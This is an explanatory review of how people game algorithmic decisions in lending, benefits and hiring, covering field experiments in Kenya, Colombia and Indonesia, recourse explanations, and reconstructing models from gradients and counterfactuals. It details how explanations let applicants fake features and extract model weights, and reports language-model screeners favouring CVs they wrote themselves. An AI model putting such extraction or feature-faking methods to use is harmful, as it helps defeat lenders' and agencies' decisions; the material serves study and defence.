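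The rule may increase a feature's weight, rather than reduce it, if the people whom the decision-maker wants to reward are also the best at gaming, because a change in behaviour is then a useful signal.

Björkegren and colleagues ran a simulation with settings that made gaming a serious problem. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data, but 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining it on their new behaviour did not solve the problem, because people then responded to the new rule. The error fell to 1,491, rose to 4,215 and kept swinging. The gaming-resistant rule had an error of 7.27 on data without gaming, much larger than the ordinary rule's, but its error was only 6.86 once people responded to it.

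The rules that the app used for income differed less dramatically. These are the payments in cents for each action:

| Behaviour | Standard rule | Gaming-resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | not used |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | not used | −0.121 |

The gaming-resistant rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the weight on sent texts by nearly three-quarters, and replaced received texts with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to change.

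### How much disclosure cost

The researchers measured error as the typical difference between what the app paid a person and what it would have paid if it had known the truth about them. Averaged over all the characteristics, Björkegren and colleagues report these errors:

| Rule | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Gaming-resistant | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). If a decision-maker switched from the hidden standard rule to the disclosed gaming-resistant one, error would rise by only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). Disclosing the gaming-resistant rule raised its own error by 11%. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported about 8% instead of 9.3%.

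Once both rules were public, the gaming-resistant rule had 11% lower error than the standard one, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily have been due to chance.

The 23% is uncertain because many participants had earlier been paid to change one of the behaviours in the rule, which could have taught them how to do it. When the appendix repeats the comparison without these people, the standard rule's error is $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when shown, so disclosure no longer seems to increase the error. The $5.12 is very imprecise, with a standard error of 45 cents, but the gaming-resistant rule still has the lower error whether the rules are hidden or shown. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that the gaming-resistant rule works than it does about how much disclosure increases the error of a standard one.

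The choice of characteristics may also have exaggerated how much disclosure usually raises the error. The researchers preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably, which they acknowledge tends to select rules that are sensitive to gaming. For income, disclosing the standard rule raised the error only from $3.55 to $3.68.

A decision-maker could also leave out the features that are easy to change. For income, the researchers' model predicts that this would work nearly as well as the gaming-resistant rule. A disclosed rule restricted to the half of the behaviours that are hardest to change would have an error of $3.60, compared with $3.59 for the gaming-resistant rule and $3.88 for the standard one. Someone would still have to find out which behaviours are hard to change, and the survey suggests that guessing is not a good way to do so.

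The researchers lost a week of data to server failures, and they corrected mistakes in their cost estimates after the experiment ended. They calculated that the typical gaming-resistant rule they used still achieved 90% of the improvement that its corrected version would have.

### Why a loan applicant might respond differently

Disclosure affected participants' behaviour even though they had very little to gain from gaming. Total payments were similar in size to a typical Kenyan digital loan (about $4.80), but most of the payment did not depend on what people did. By the cost estimates above, a typical participant's best response to the standard income rule was to send about 11 fewer texts and make about one more call in the week. This would have earned them about 5 cents extra, on an average payment of $3.34.

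The payments also rose gradually with each call or text, so nearly everyone had the same small incentive to respond. A loan threshold gives an incentive only to people who narrowly miss it, but their incentive is larger because they could gain a whole loan.

The app's predictions were also poor. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so a rule based on it could be only about 1% more accurate than paying everyone the same amount. Gaming therefore could not destroy much useful information about income. It increased the error mostly by making payments vary for reasons unrelated to the characteristic being predicted. A lender with an accurate model has more accuracy to lose, and the model's larger weights would also give applicants more reason to respond.

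Each rule had at most three features, partly so that people could read it on a small phone screen. In the American survey, people did worse with four features than with two, and real credit models often have many more than four.

Participants in the transparent arm got much more help than most refused borrowers get. They saw every weight in the rule, with its sign, and could test any plan on the calculator before trying it. A borrower given only a reason code such as "number of texts sent" would not know whether to send more or fewer.

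## Which inputs can be changed without changing the facts behind them?

The phone users in Kenya found it much easier to change their texts than their calls, and the texts they sent were real, so there was no false statement for the app to detect. Applications for loans, jobs and benefits mix features like these with others that the applicant types into a form or can't change. How much an explanation helps someone game the decision depends on which features it names and who supplies their values.

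### Where the value of a feature comes from

Nobody can change their age or place of birth, so an explanation that names age gives an honest applicant nothing to act on. In tests on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, Avasarala and colleagues therefore treat age and sex as impossible to change. But if an online lender doesn't check identification such as a passport, applicants can enter a false date of birth, and they can learn from the explanation that doing so might help.

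Other organisations supply an applicant's repayment history and card balances, so the applicant can't just type in better ones. To game these features, the applicant has to change what the records show. Someone refused for using 99% of their available credit could borrow from a relative, pay off the card before the lender checks, and then run the balance up again. The explanation helps by showing which record to change. Verifying the record does little to protect the lender, because it is accurate and the applicant has made no false statement that could be penalised. Features that take a long time to change are a better safeguard, since an applicant can arrange a low balance in a day but needs years to build a clean payment history.

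Self-reported features, such as savings or household size, are the easiest to game if nobody checks them. Entering a false figure is as easy as entering a true one, so applicants mostly need to know which figure to falsify and by how much. They can learn which figure from a reason code, and both the figure and the amount from a counterfactual. Checking is also most effective for these features, because a bank statement, for example, can show that a savings figure is false.

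An essay or CV has no single true value to check. An employer can confirm a degree, but can't easily show that "led a team" should have been "worked in a team". Applicants can also reword a true account, as participants in the hotel-review experiment had to, without saying anything that deserves a penalty. Edits based on an explanation that highlights words therefore take little effort and carry little risk, and AI tools now make the writing even easier. The main obstacle is that these explanations often highlight the wrong words.

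Income may be easy to fake at a lender that relies on the application form and hard to fake at one that asks for payslips. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) conclude in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* that whether people can game a feature depends on the institution's verification policy as much as on the feature.

### What checks and penalties do

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti treat checking as an addition to the price of faking. For an applicant who is g points short, the price of faking feature j is

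g·cⱼ/wⱼ + pⱼ·Δ

The first part is the cost of the fake itself, where cⱼ is the cost per unit and wⱼ is the feature's weight. In the second part, pⱼ is the chance of being caught and Δ is the difference between being accepted and being caught. Someone who is caught loses the favourable decision and may also pay a penalty.

In their example, an applicant is one point short and every feature has a weight of 1. Acceptance is worth 1 and being caught costs 1, so Δ is 2. The applicant can pass honestly by earning a credential or a higher income, or dishonestly by overstating income or assets:

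| Way to pass | Price with no checks | Price if checks catch 5% | Price if checks catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a higher income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overstate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant does best to lie about assets when the check rate is 5%, and to earn the credential when it is 40%. At 20%, both options cost 0.6. If every honest way to pass cost more than acceptance was worth, stricter checks would lead the applicant to give up rather than improve.

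An explanation doesn't make any of these inputs easier or harder to fake, but an applicant who doesn't know that assets count can't choose the easiest lie. If a lender mentions assets in its refusal letters, it can expect false claims about them and check those first. It may then be able to keep a feature that predicts repayment well, even though people could fake it.

Only the product of pⱼ and Δ matters to the applicant, so a 40% chance of losing 2 deters as well as an 8% chance of losing 10. But the two policies are not equally good for honest people, because checks sometimes flag them by mistake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who cares about everyone's welfare prefers milder penalties and more checks. They also show that welfare is highest with just enough checking to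 deter gaming, and that a firm may sensibly tolerate some gaming by people who have little to lose if caught.

These results assume that applicants know the chance of being caught and that this chance doesn't depend on the size of the lie. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that a good audit policy is much easier to work out when everyone above a threshold succeeds than when applicants compete for a limited number of places.

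### Causes of repayment and mere signs of it

Checks can't catch someone who truthfully reports a change that has no effect on repayment. The invented lender from the first section refused an applicant who was 7 points short. Suppose this person has a 20% chance of defaulting, and every £1,000 of debt they really pay off lowers that chance by 2 percentage points. Length of residence doesn't itself affect the chance of default. Long-term residents default less only because people with steady lives tend to stay in one place. The lender earns £1,000 on a repaid loan and loses £5,500 on a default.

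| Change | Score | Real default risk | Lender's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay off £3,500 of debt | 65 | 13% | gain of £155 |
| Nine years at the address instead of two | 65 | 20% | loss of £300 |

Both changes add 7 points, so the score doesn't show which applicant is the better risk. The lender loses the same amount whether the second applicant lied about the nine years or really stayed seven more years to get the loan. Paying off debt is improvement because it changes a cause of repayment, but the extra years are gaming even when they are real, because they are only correlated with repayment. Miller and colleagues make the general point that only changing a cause of the outcome can improve the outcome.

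A rule can still encourage improvement without using any causal feature, as the first section mentioned. Miller and colleagues prove this with an example that fits their software company. Suppose the company scores applicants only on open-source contributions, which are a result of skill and not a cause of it. An applicant can add s units of study, which does raise skill, and z units of contributions, at a total cost of

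½(1.25s² − 1.5sz + 1.25z²)

The middle term is negative because study makes contributions easier to write. An applicant who maximises z minus this cost will choose 1.25 units of contributions and 0.75 of study. The company never measures study, but the applicant studies anyway because it lowers the cost of those contributions from 0.98 to 0.63. If the middle term were zero, the applicant would not study.

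*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, examines more generally when a decision-maker can choose a rule that makes people put effort into the activities the decision-maker wants. This depends on whether people could get the same results with less effort by doing something else. Suppose an employer scores applicants on a coding test and a portfolio. An hour of practice adds 2 points to the test and 1 to the portfolio, while an hour of copying other people's projects adds 3 to the portfolio and nothing to the test. Practice raises the total score more than copying does as long as the test has more weight than the portfolio.

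Now suppose that the test questions leak, and an hour spent memorising them adds 4 points to the test. Half an hour of memorising and half an hour of copying add 2 points to the test and 1.5 to the portfolio, at least as many on each as an hour of practice adds, so no positive weights can make practice the best use of an hour. The employer has to change the test or check for copying instead of adjusting the formula. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) finds that it can be computationally hard to find a rule that rewards the desired kinds of effort, even when applicants know the whole rule.

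One response to gaming is to use only causal features. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, such a rule stays accurate as people adapt, while rules that exploit accidental correlations risk gaming. But Shrivastava and colleagues point out that decision-makers often don't know which features are causes, and intuition is a poor substitute. For example, rewarding punctuality sounds as if it should make workers more productive, but according to evidence cited by Miller and colleagues, it does not.

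### Colombia: officials with the formula

In the 1990s Colombia began to score poor families from 0 (poorest) to 100, using a weighted formula based on household interviews about housing, utilities, education and family circumstances. In towns and cities, a family with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that scores just above the cutoff became much less common than scores just below it when local officials received the formula.

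The working paper of the same name, Camacho and Conover (2010), covers about 18 million urban residents whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003. The central government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet some time after July 1997. From 1998, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew in later years. National household surveys from 1997 and 2003, which didn't affect anyone's benefits, show no such gap when scored with the same formula.

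Some families lied, and some reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview. But much of the evidence points to cheating by officials. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all scored 31. Their answers about schooling, earnings and possessions were identical, and the records listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Across the country, Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey.

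The officials, or people working for them, mostly seem to have changed the answers and let the computer calculate the score. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched. Officials could do this far more effectively once they knew which answers produced a low score. Before 1998, when many people still believed that an interview was enough to qualify, officials' cruder way to win favour was to conduct more interviews just before elections.

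The motive was probably to win votes. In the six months before a mayoral election, the gap at the cutoff was larger in places with closer contests, but closeness made no difference at other times. The gap was also slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, which may have made cheating riskier.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, about a third of the number who should have qualified. The government did not release the formula at random, so other changes around 1998 could have contributed, including families' growing awareness that they needed a low score and not just an interview. But the 1999 recession can't explain a gap exactly at 47, and neither can the formula, which doesn't produce one when the researchers run through all the possible answers.

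### Indonesia: households with only the questions

Indonesian households knew much less about their government's formula. In 2015, the government interviewed 25 million households to decide who should receive benefits. It explained this purpose at village meetings but kept the formula secret. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) worked with the government to vary the questionnaire at random across all 34 provinces. Interviewers asked households in some provinces whether they owned a flat-screen television, and asked households in the others how many rooms they had. In a separate draw, each province was assigned a question about either mobile phone SIM cards or modern toilets.

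The researchers then used a separate national survey of almost 300,000 households, which had no role in deciding benefits. In March 2016, households in provinces with the television question were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning a flat-screen television, a relative fall of about 15%. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported. By March 2017, the effect on televisions had disappeared.

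People had kept buying televisions but hidden them. Shops' sales data showed no fall in the provinces where people were asked about televisions. Sales would have had to fall by 61% for the drop in reported ownership to be real, but Banerjee and colleagues could rule out a fall of more than about 4%. Phone companies' records showed no fall in SIM cards either, though that estimate is less precise.

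Televisions are also easier to hide than rooms or toilets, since a family can put one under a sheet. SIM cards are easy to hide too, but nearly everyone has some, so people may not have thought of them as a sign of wealth. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that hiding a television would raise many households' chance of qualifying by about 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for lying about the other items. Households couldn't have known these figures, but they seem to have guessed correctly which item mattered most.

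The households changed their answers even though they knew only the name of a feature and not its weight, which is similar to being given a reason code. The result is weaker than the sample size suggests, because only 34 provinces were randomised. The effect on televisions is clear in the main analysis, but without control variables it is not statistically significant after correcting for testing four questions.

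The experiment also couldn't have detected the kind of cheating that Camacho and Conover found. Banerjee and colleagues measured what households told a different survey and what they bought, and neither would have shown that an official had altered the benefit records. Together, the two studies suggest that households with a list of questions will hide a television, while officials with the whole formula can change the results for millions of people. Decision-makers should therefore count the staff, brokers and advisers who handle many applications among those who might misuse an explanation.

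### Do recommended changes still work after retraining?

Gaming can also stop working once the lender retrains its model on the resulting loans. Suppose 100 applicants whom the invented lender had refused get loans by falsely claiming nine years at their address, and 20% of them default. Another 100 borrowers have the same income and debt but really have lived at their address for nine years, and 13% of them default. When the lender retrains on all 200 loans, it finds a default rate of 16.5%. That is above its break-even rate of about 15.4%, so it now refuses everyone with these details, including the real long-term residents. Applicants who paid off £3,500 of debt default only 13% of the time, so they still get loans.

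König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, studied this effect for changes that the decision-maker itself recommends. In their example, a company tells rejected software engineers to earn a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The degree teaches them something, but they can increase their GitHub activity without learning anything by using tools that post daily contributions automatically. If many applicants use these tools, the retrained model will no longer use GitHub activity.

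Researchers compared ordinary counterfactual explanations with a method that recommends only changes likely to make the applicant better qualified. One test used college admissions data to predict students' first-year grades. After many applicants had followed the counterfactual explanations and the model had been retrained, those applicants' acceptance rate fell by nearly 80%. It didn't change with the other method. The researchers had deliberately made the non-causal feature easier to change, so the counterfactual explanations always recommended changing it. The test therefore shows how badly such recommendations can fail, but it doesn't measure how often they fail.

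Changing a cause is not always safe either. In another of König and colleagues' examples, 55% of applicants with both a degree and GitHub activity are initially qualified, and the company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. It tells rejected applicants to get a degree. The degree helps them, but they started out weaker, and only 18% become qualified. If they make up a fifth of the new data, the qualified share of applicants with both features drops to about 43%, and the retrained model rejects them all. König and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain assumptions, for example if each feature is a simple sum of its causes and random noise.

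When places are limited, recommended changes can fail even if the model stays the same. Suppose 100 people apply for 40 places, and 20 of those rejected raise their scores exactly to the old cutoff. All 20 rank just behind the 40 who already had places, so none gets in. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulated this on four real datasets and two artificial ones. People told to aim for the old cutoff put in effort but hardly improved their chances compared with doing nothing.

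Higher targets worked better but required more effort. On a dataset of Californians' incomes, with places for 40% of applicants, Jabbari's method got 9.6% of the rejected applicants accepted when each could make only small changes, and 51.4% when each could make changes up to six times as large. The average effort, on the study's scale, rose from 0.05 to 1.11. A single higher target for everyone achieved about the same acceptance rate as the larger changes, with an effort of 0.61. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) proposes recommendations designed to remain valid for a set period, so that applicants have time to carry them out before reapplying. Someone faking the change gets the same extra time, unless the decision-maker checks whether the change is real.

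## What changes when people can try repeatedly, pool explanations or use AI tools?

Most of the applicants discussed so far had one explanation and one more attempt. If that attempt fails, they learn only that the change was not enough, and they may wait months for another. But a customer using the online insurance simulator mentioned earlier can enter fifty sets of details in an afternoon and see the result of each. Someone who can experiment like this needs an explanation much less, because they can see from the results what works.

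### What repeated outputs reveal

Suppose a website shows the applicant in the three-feature example the score for any input. The applicant's current values, 40 on A, 60 on B and 65 on C, score 51. One more point on A alone raises the score to 51.5, on B alone to 51.3, and on C alone to 51.2. These four queries reveal slopes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, including the slope for B, which the SHAP values did not show. If the model is curved, the applicant can test a larger change on the website before making it.

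If the website shows only acceptance or refusal, small changes usually reveal nothing, so the applicant has to look for the point where the answer changes. The model accepts 100 on B and refuses 80. It then accepts 90 but refuses 85, 88 and 89, so after six tests the applicant knows that B must reach 90. In the same way, the applicant can find that 58 on A would be enough, or 80 on both B and C. So 18 points on A have the same effect as 30 on B, and 15 points on C have the same effect as 10 on B, which means that the weights are in the ratio 5:3:2. The applicant can now predict every decision without having seen any scores, because doubling all the weights and the threshold would leave every decision unchanged.

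A counterfactual explanation can replace the whole search. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one is enough to recover a linear rule if it is the nearest accepted input by straight-line distance. For this applicant, that input is the mixture calculated earlier, with 11.8 more points on A, 7.1 on B and 4.7 on C. These changes are again in the ratio 5:3:2, and the input lies exactly on the threshold. If the decision-maker instead minimises the total number of points changed, the counterfactual changes only A. Recovering a rule with p features can then take up to p + 1 well-chosen counterfactuals.

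| What each answer contains | Answers needed for three features | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 4 | The weights |
| The slopes | 1 | The weights |
| The nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance | 1 | The relative weights and the threshold |
| The nearest counterfactual by total points changed | Up to 4 | The relative weights and the threshold |
| Acceptance or refusal | More, depending on the precision needed | The relative weights and the threshold, approximately |

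These proofs assume that the person knows the model is linear and that each counterfactual is exactly the nearest one. A real letter might round its figures or leave out features that nobody can change.

An explanation therefore reduces the number of attempts people need, but they can sometimes succeed without one. In the hotel-review experiment, people who could watch the model's output as they typed flipped some decisions without any explanation. Needing fewer attempts matters most when attempts are limited. A loan applicant can't submit a thousand test applications, and each one may lower their credit score. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) mentions a harmless use of reconstruction that avoids this problem, which is to let people judge their chances on a copy of the model without formally applying.

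Fraud and spam detection are at the other extreme. The same people try repeatedly, have a lot to gain, and often find out quickly whether an attempt succeeded. They can learn a good deal from the outcomes alone, and explanations of individual decisions could help them learn faster.

### Reconstructing a model from its gradients

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, by Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), was an early study of how quickly someone can reconstruct a model from its explanations. It examines gradient explanations, which list the slope of the model's score for every feature at one input. For a model with 100 features, a query that returns a score reveals one number, while a query that returns a gradient reveals 100. If the model is linear, those 100 numbers are its weights.

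Their main theorem covers a small neural network with d features and h hidden units:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ·max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Each unit adds up the features with its own weights Aᵢ and contributes only if the sum is positive. While no unit switches on or off, the network is linear and its gradient stays the same. When a unit switches, the gradient jumps by exactly that unit's contribution.

The reconstruction method looks for these jumps along a random line through the space of inputs. It keeps halving a segment of the line until only one unit switches there. Subtracting the gradient on one side of the switch from the gradient on the other gives that unit's weights, except for their sign. After finding all h units, the method works out the signs by solving equations based on the network's outputs.

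Milli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this method recovers the whole network using a number of queries proportional to h log h, regardless of the number of features. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights. Without gradients, the number of queries must be at least proportional to d × h. For example, a network with 100 features and 10 units has 1,010 parameters, so recovering them takes roughly a thousand scores, while about ten gradients contain as many numbers. The method also works with scores alone if it estimates each gradient from d small changes, as the applicant did on the website, so gradients reduce the number of queries by a factor of about d but aren't necessary for recovering the network.

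Milli and colleagues also tried to copy image classifiers. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, or 1,000 that returned only outputs. For two larger networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold, but they helped very little when the copy of one of these networks had a different design from the original. The gradients came from a hypothetical service, and few refused applicants receive anything like them.

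### What later work found

Later, *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries (2021)* showed that outputs alone are enough for any network with one hidden layer, without the condition on the units' weights. *From Counterfactuals to Trees (2025)* used counterfactual explanations to exactly reconstruct decision trees and models that combine many trees. That method needs the nearest counterfactual within a region the person specifies. Real explanation services rarely provide this, according to *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

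*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) compares 13 studies of model reconstruction and finds that the type of explanation matters a great deal. Gradients can nearly reveal a model's parameters, and counterfactuals show where its decision boundary lies, but influence scores mostly just indicate which features to vary next.

Even that suggestion may be worth little. Magara and colleagues studied an existing method that copies a model by repeatedly changing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They compared it with a version that changes randomly chosen features, using six datasets and five types of model, with at most 1,000 queries each. Copies made with SHAP agreed with the original model 0.16 percentage points less often than copies made with random choices, and copies made with LIME agreed 0.64 points less often. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

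One part of the LIME explanations did help. For tables of numbers, LIME divides each feature into ranges, and using the edges of these ranges to choose new test values raised agreement by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41. But by default, the edges are quartiles of the background data, so anyone with a few similar records can estimate them. A method that used such estimates and no explanations did better than the original method by 3.8 points on average, though it did worse on datasets with only categorical features.

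These results are about copying a whole model when every answer includes probabilities and the type of model is known. An applicant who wants only one approval needs to know much less, but can also make far fewer queries. A counterfactual could still save that applicant most of the work.

### Pooling explanations

People can also learn more by combining their explanations. The applicant above found three inputs on the threshold by trial and error, but three refused people could each have received one of those inputs as a counterfactual. If they shared these, they would know the whole rule after one application each.

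SHAP values also reveal more when people compare them. Suppose a second refused applicant has 60 on A, 50 on B and 50 on C:

| Feature | First applicant's value and SHAP value | Second applicant's value and SHAP value | Difference in SHAP ÷ difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, −5 | 60, +5 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 |
| B | 60, 0 | 50, −3 | −3 ÷ −10 = 0.3 |
| C | 65, +3 | 50, 0 | −3 ÷ −15 = 0.2 |

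Together, the two applicants can recover all three weights, even B's, without knowing the population averages, which cancel out. Magara and colleagues used only the ranking of the scores, so their result doesn't contradict this.

The calculation works only if both explanations come from the same version of a linear model. If the model adds up a separate curve for each feature, every new explanation reveals a point on each curve, and an adviser with many clients could gradually trace them. If features interact, the differences between explanations are harder to interpret. Pooled reason codes reveal less, since a hundred refusal letters might show which features the lender uses but not how much anyone should change them.

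Past decisions are useful even without explanations. If a lender with a linear rule refuses someone with 60 on B and accepts an otherwise identical person with 90, it must also accept any otherwise identical person with more than 90. Otto and colleagues show how to calculate everything that follows in this way from a set of past decisions, even if nobody chose the cases for that purpose.

Sharing explanations can expose private data. Oksuz and colleagues describe research in which people reconstructed someone's private data from that person's SHAP values. In the example above, anyone who knows that A has a weight of 0.5 and an average of 50 can work out from a SHAP value of −5 that the applicant's value for A is 40. An applicant who posts an explanation online might therefore reveal their income without stating it.

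### Why some groups learn more than others

What people learn by pooling information depends on whom they know. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, model applicants who can't see a linear rule but know the features and scores of earlier applicants from their own group. They prove that each group learns only the part of the rule that its members' cases reveal. If nobody in a group has ever had a credit card, for example, the group can't learn from its members' scores how having one affects the score. The model assumes that people are cautious and leave such features alone.

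Suppose two groups face weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on features A, B and C, and the effort needed to change any feature rises with the square of the change, at the same rate for every feature and both groups. In the model, people change each feature in proportion to the weight they have learned, so the gain in score is the sum of the squares of those weights. A group that knows about A and B gains 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, while a group that knows about B and C gains 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. The first group gains more than twice as much, although neither is more able or willing to change.

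Bechavod and colleagues mainly study real improvement, but people could use the same knowledge for gaming. In simulations on the Taiwanese credit card data, they divided people by age, education or marital status and assumed that each group learned the five main patterns in its own data. The gap in improvement between younger and older people was almost seven times as large as the gap between the education groups. The simulations show how differences in the groups' data could lead to unequal gains, but they don't measure how much real friends and relatives learn from each other.

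In this model, unequal information could leave a group worse off only if the groups also had different kinds of costs of changing their features, for example if changing one feature affected another in one group but not in the other.

*The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) considers applicants who receive an unreliable signal of the rule. If they treat the signal as accurate, inequality between groups can grow without limit as the signal gets worse. The group that can change more easily may suffer more, probably because its members act more strongly on wrong information. If applicants instead weigh the signal against what they already believed, the inequality stays within limits.

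### Language models as advisers

An applicant without well-informed friends can ask a language model. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, compared the advice of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with a theoretical best response. They simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings and asked the models how much effort each applicant should put into each feature. The models did not see the scoring rule, while the theoretical applicants knew its slopes. The table shows the average increase in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

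| Setting | Best response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The language models came close to the best response for law school, where the only features were grades and an admission test score. On loans, they achieved about a tenth of the possible gain or less. The loan rule mostly rewarded having more real estate loans, and the best response put most of its effort there. GPT-5 put almost no effort into real estate loans and advised people to earn more, reduce their debts and use less of their available credit. The rule hardly rewarded this sensible advice, but in one version of the simulation, following it made people more likely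 to repay than the best response did.

The table shows gains in score without subtracting the effort, so GPT-5's higher figure for hiring doesn't mean its plan was better once effort is counted. The best response was also simplified, because it ignored the threshold. All three language models are more than a year old, and a newer one might give better advice. But it would still have to guess that a lender rewards real estate loans, unless the applicant could supply an explanation or some past decisions.

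Language models do much better when they can read the rules. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked 20 models to explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. One family was ineligible for public housing both because its assets were over the limit and because it owned a suitable home. A model correctly explained the asset problem but did not mention the home, so a family that acted on the explanation would be refused again.

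An explanation passed the test if changing some of the facts it cited could reverse the decision. When a refusal had several reasons, the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 92% to 99% of the time, but they averaged 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Without the text of the rules, the best open model's pass rate fell from 97% to 58%, and its pass rate for public housing fell from 100% to 15%.

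Passing this test doesn't mean the specific advice would work. Arunkumar V also asked 13 models, most of them small, to write to the applicant. The exact changes they proposed would have reversed the refusal in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

### AI tools that write applications

The best evidence on real decisions comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term jobs. In April 2023 it gave some of its paying members a one-click tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job. Employers could not see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analysed more than five million applications from before and after the launch.

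Access to the tool made letters match the job descriptions more closely, especially for people who had previously written less tailored letters. It also raised the chance of a reply from the employer by 5.2%, but this estimate is not robust. A clearer change was a 52% fall in the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply. Employers relied more on workers' past record on the site, and its correlation with replies rose by 22%.

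Much the same happens when a lender retrains its model after many applicants have inflated a feature. Before the tool, a tailored letter was evidence of effort or ability. Once anyone with access could produce one in a click, employers could learn less from one, even when the applicant had written it without the tool. Newcomers with no record on the site may lose the most, though Cui and colleagues found no sign that total hiring or wages changed.

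In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert used data from the same website to estimate what would happen if written applications no longer revealed anything about ability. In their model, employers hire more low-ability and fewer high-ability workers, and the total benefit to workers and employers falls by 1%. These results are for a hypothetical market, while Cui and colleagues measured what happened after the launch.

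A Dutch experiment also found little benefit for applicants. IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026) reports that economists at Tilburg University had some job-seekers write cover letters with AI and others without it. AI improved the letters but hardly increased the chance of an interview. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* reports that recruiters from four large companies judged the letters, and that the improvements were mostly in generic parts such as the opening and closing.

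The result may differ if a language model also screens the CVs. FeedBagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* summarises a paper in which language models preferred CVs they had written themselves. In simulated hiring decisions, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than other equally qualified applicants.

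Reports of AI use are much more common than measurements of this kind. About a third of ChatGPT users have reportedly used it in a job search, according to Hospitality Net's *AI hiring is here. It's making companies — and job seekers — miserable*. Cui and colleagues cite a 45% rise in LinkedIn job applications in a year, which many people attribute to AI. Neither figure shows that AI has changed who gets hired.

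However, more applications give people more chances to test a model. A tool that submitted applications for thousands of people and recorded the replies could test many versions of a CV and pool the results. Its users might then learn what an employer's model rewards without receiving an explanation.

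## How can an organisation explain decisions without making them easy to game?

Some organisations try to prevent gaming by explaining as little as possible, but applicants can still learn about the decision rule in other ways. In Germany, volunteers in the OpenSCHUFA project collected people's data to reverse-engineer the credit bureau SCHUFA's secret scores. When an organisation hides its rule, applicants act on guesses about it, and wrong guesses can harm the organisation more than openness would.

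### When secrecy hurts the decision-maker

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* defines the "price of opacity" as the decision-maker's error rate when applicants respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. If this difference is positive, the decision-maker would make fewer errors by publishing the rule. The definition assumes that the decision-maker has already adjusted its rule to applicants who know the rule.

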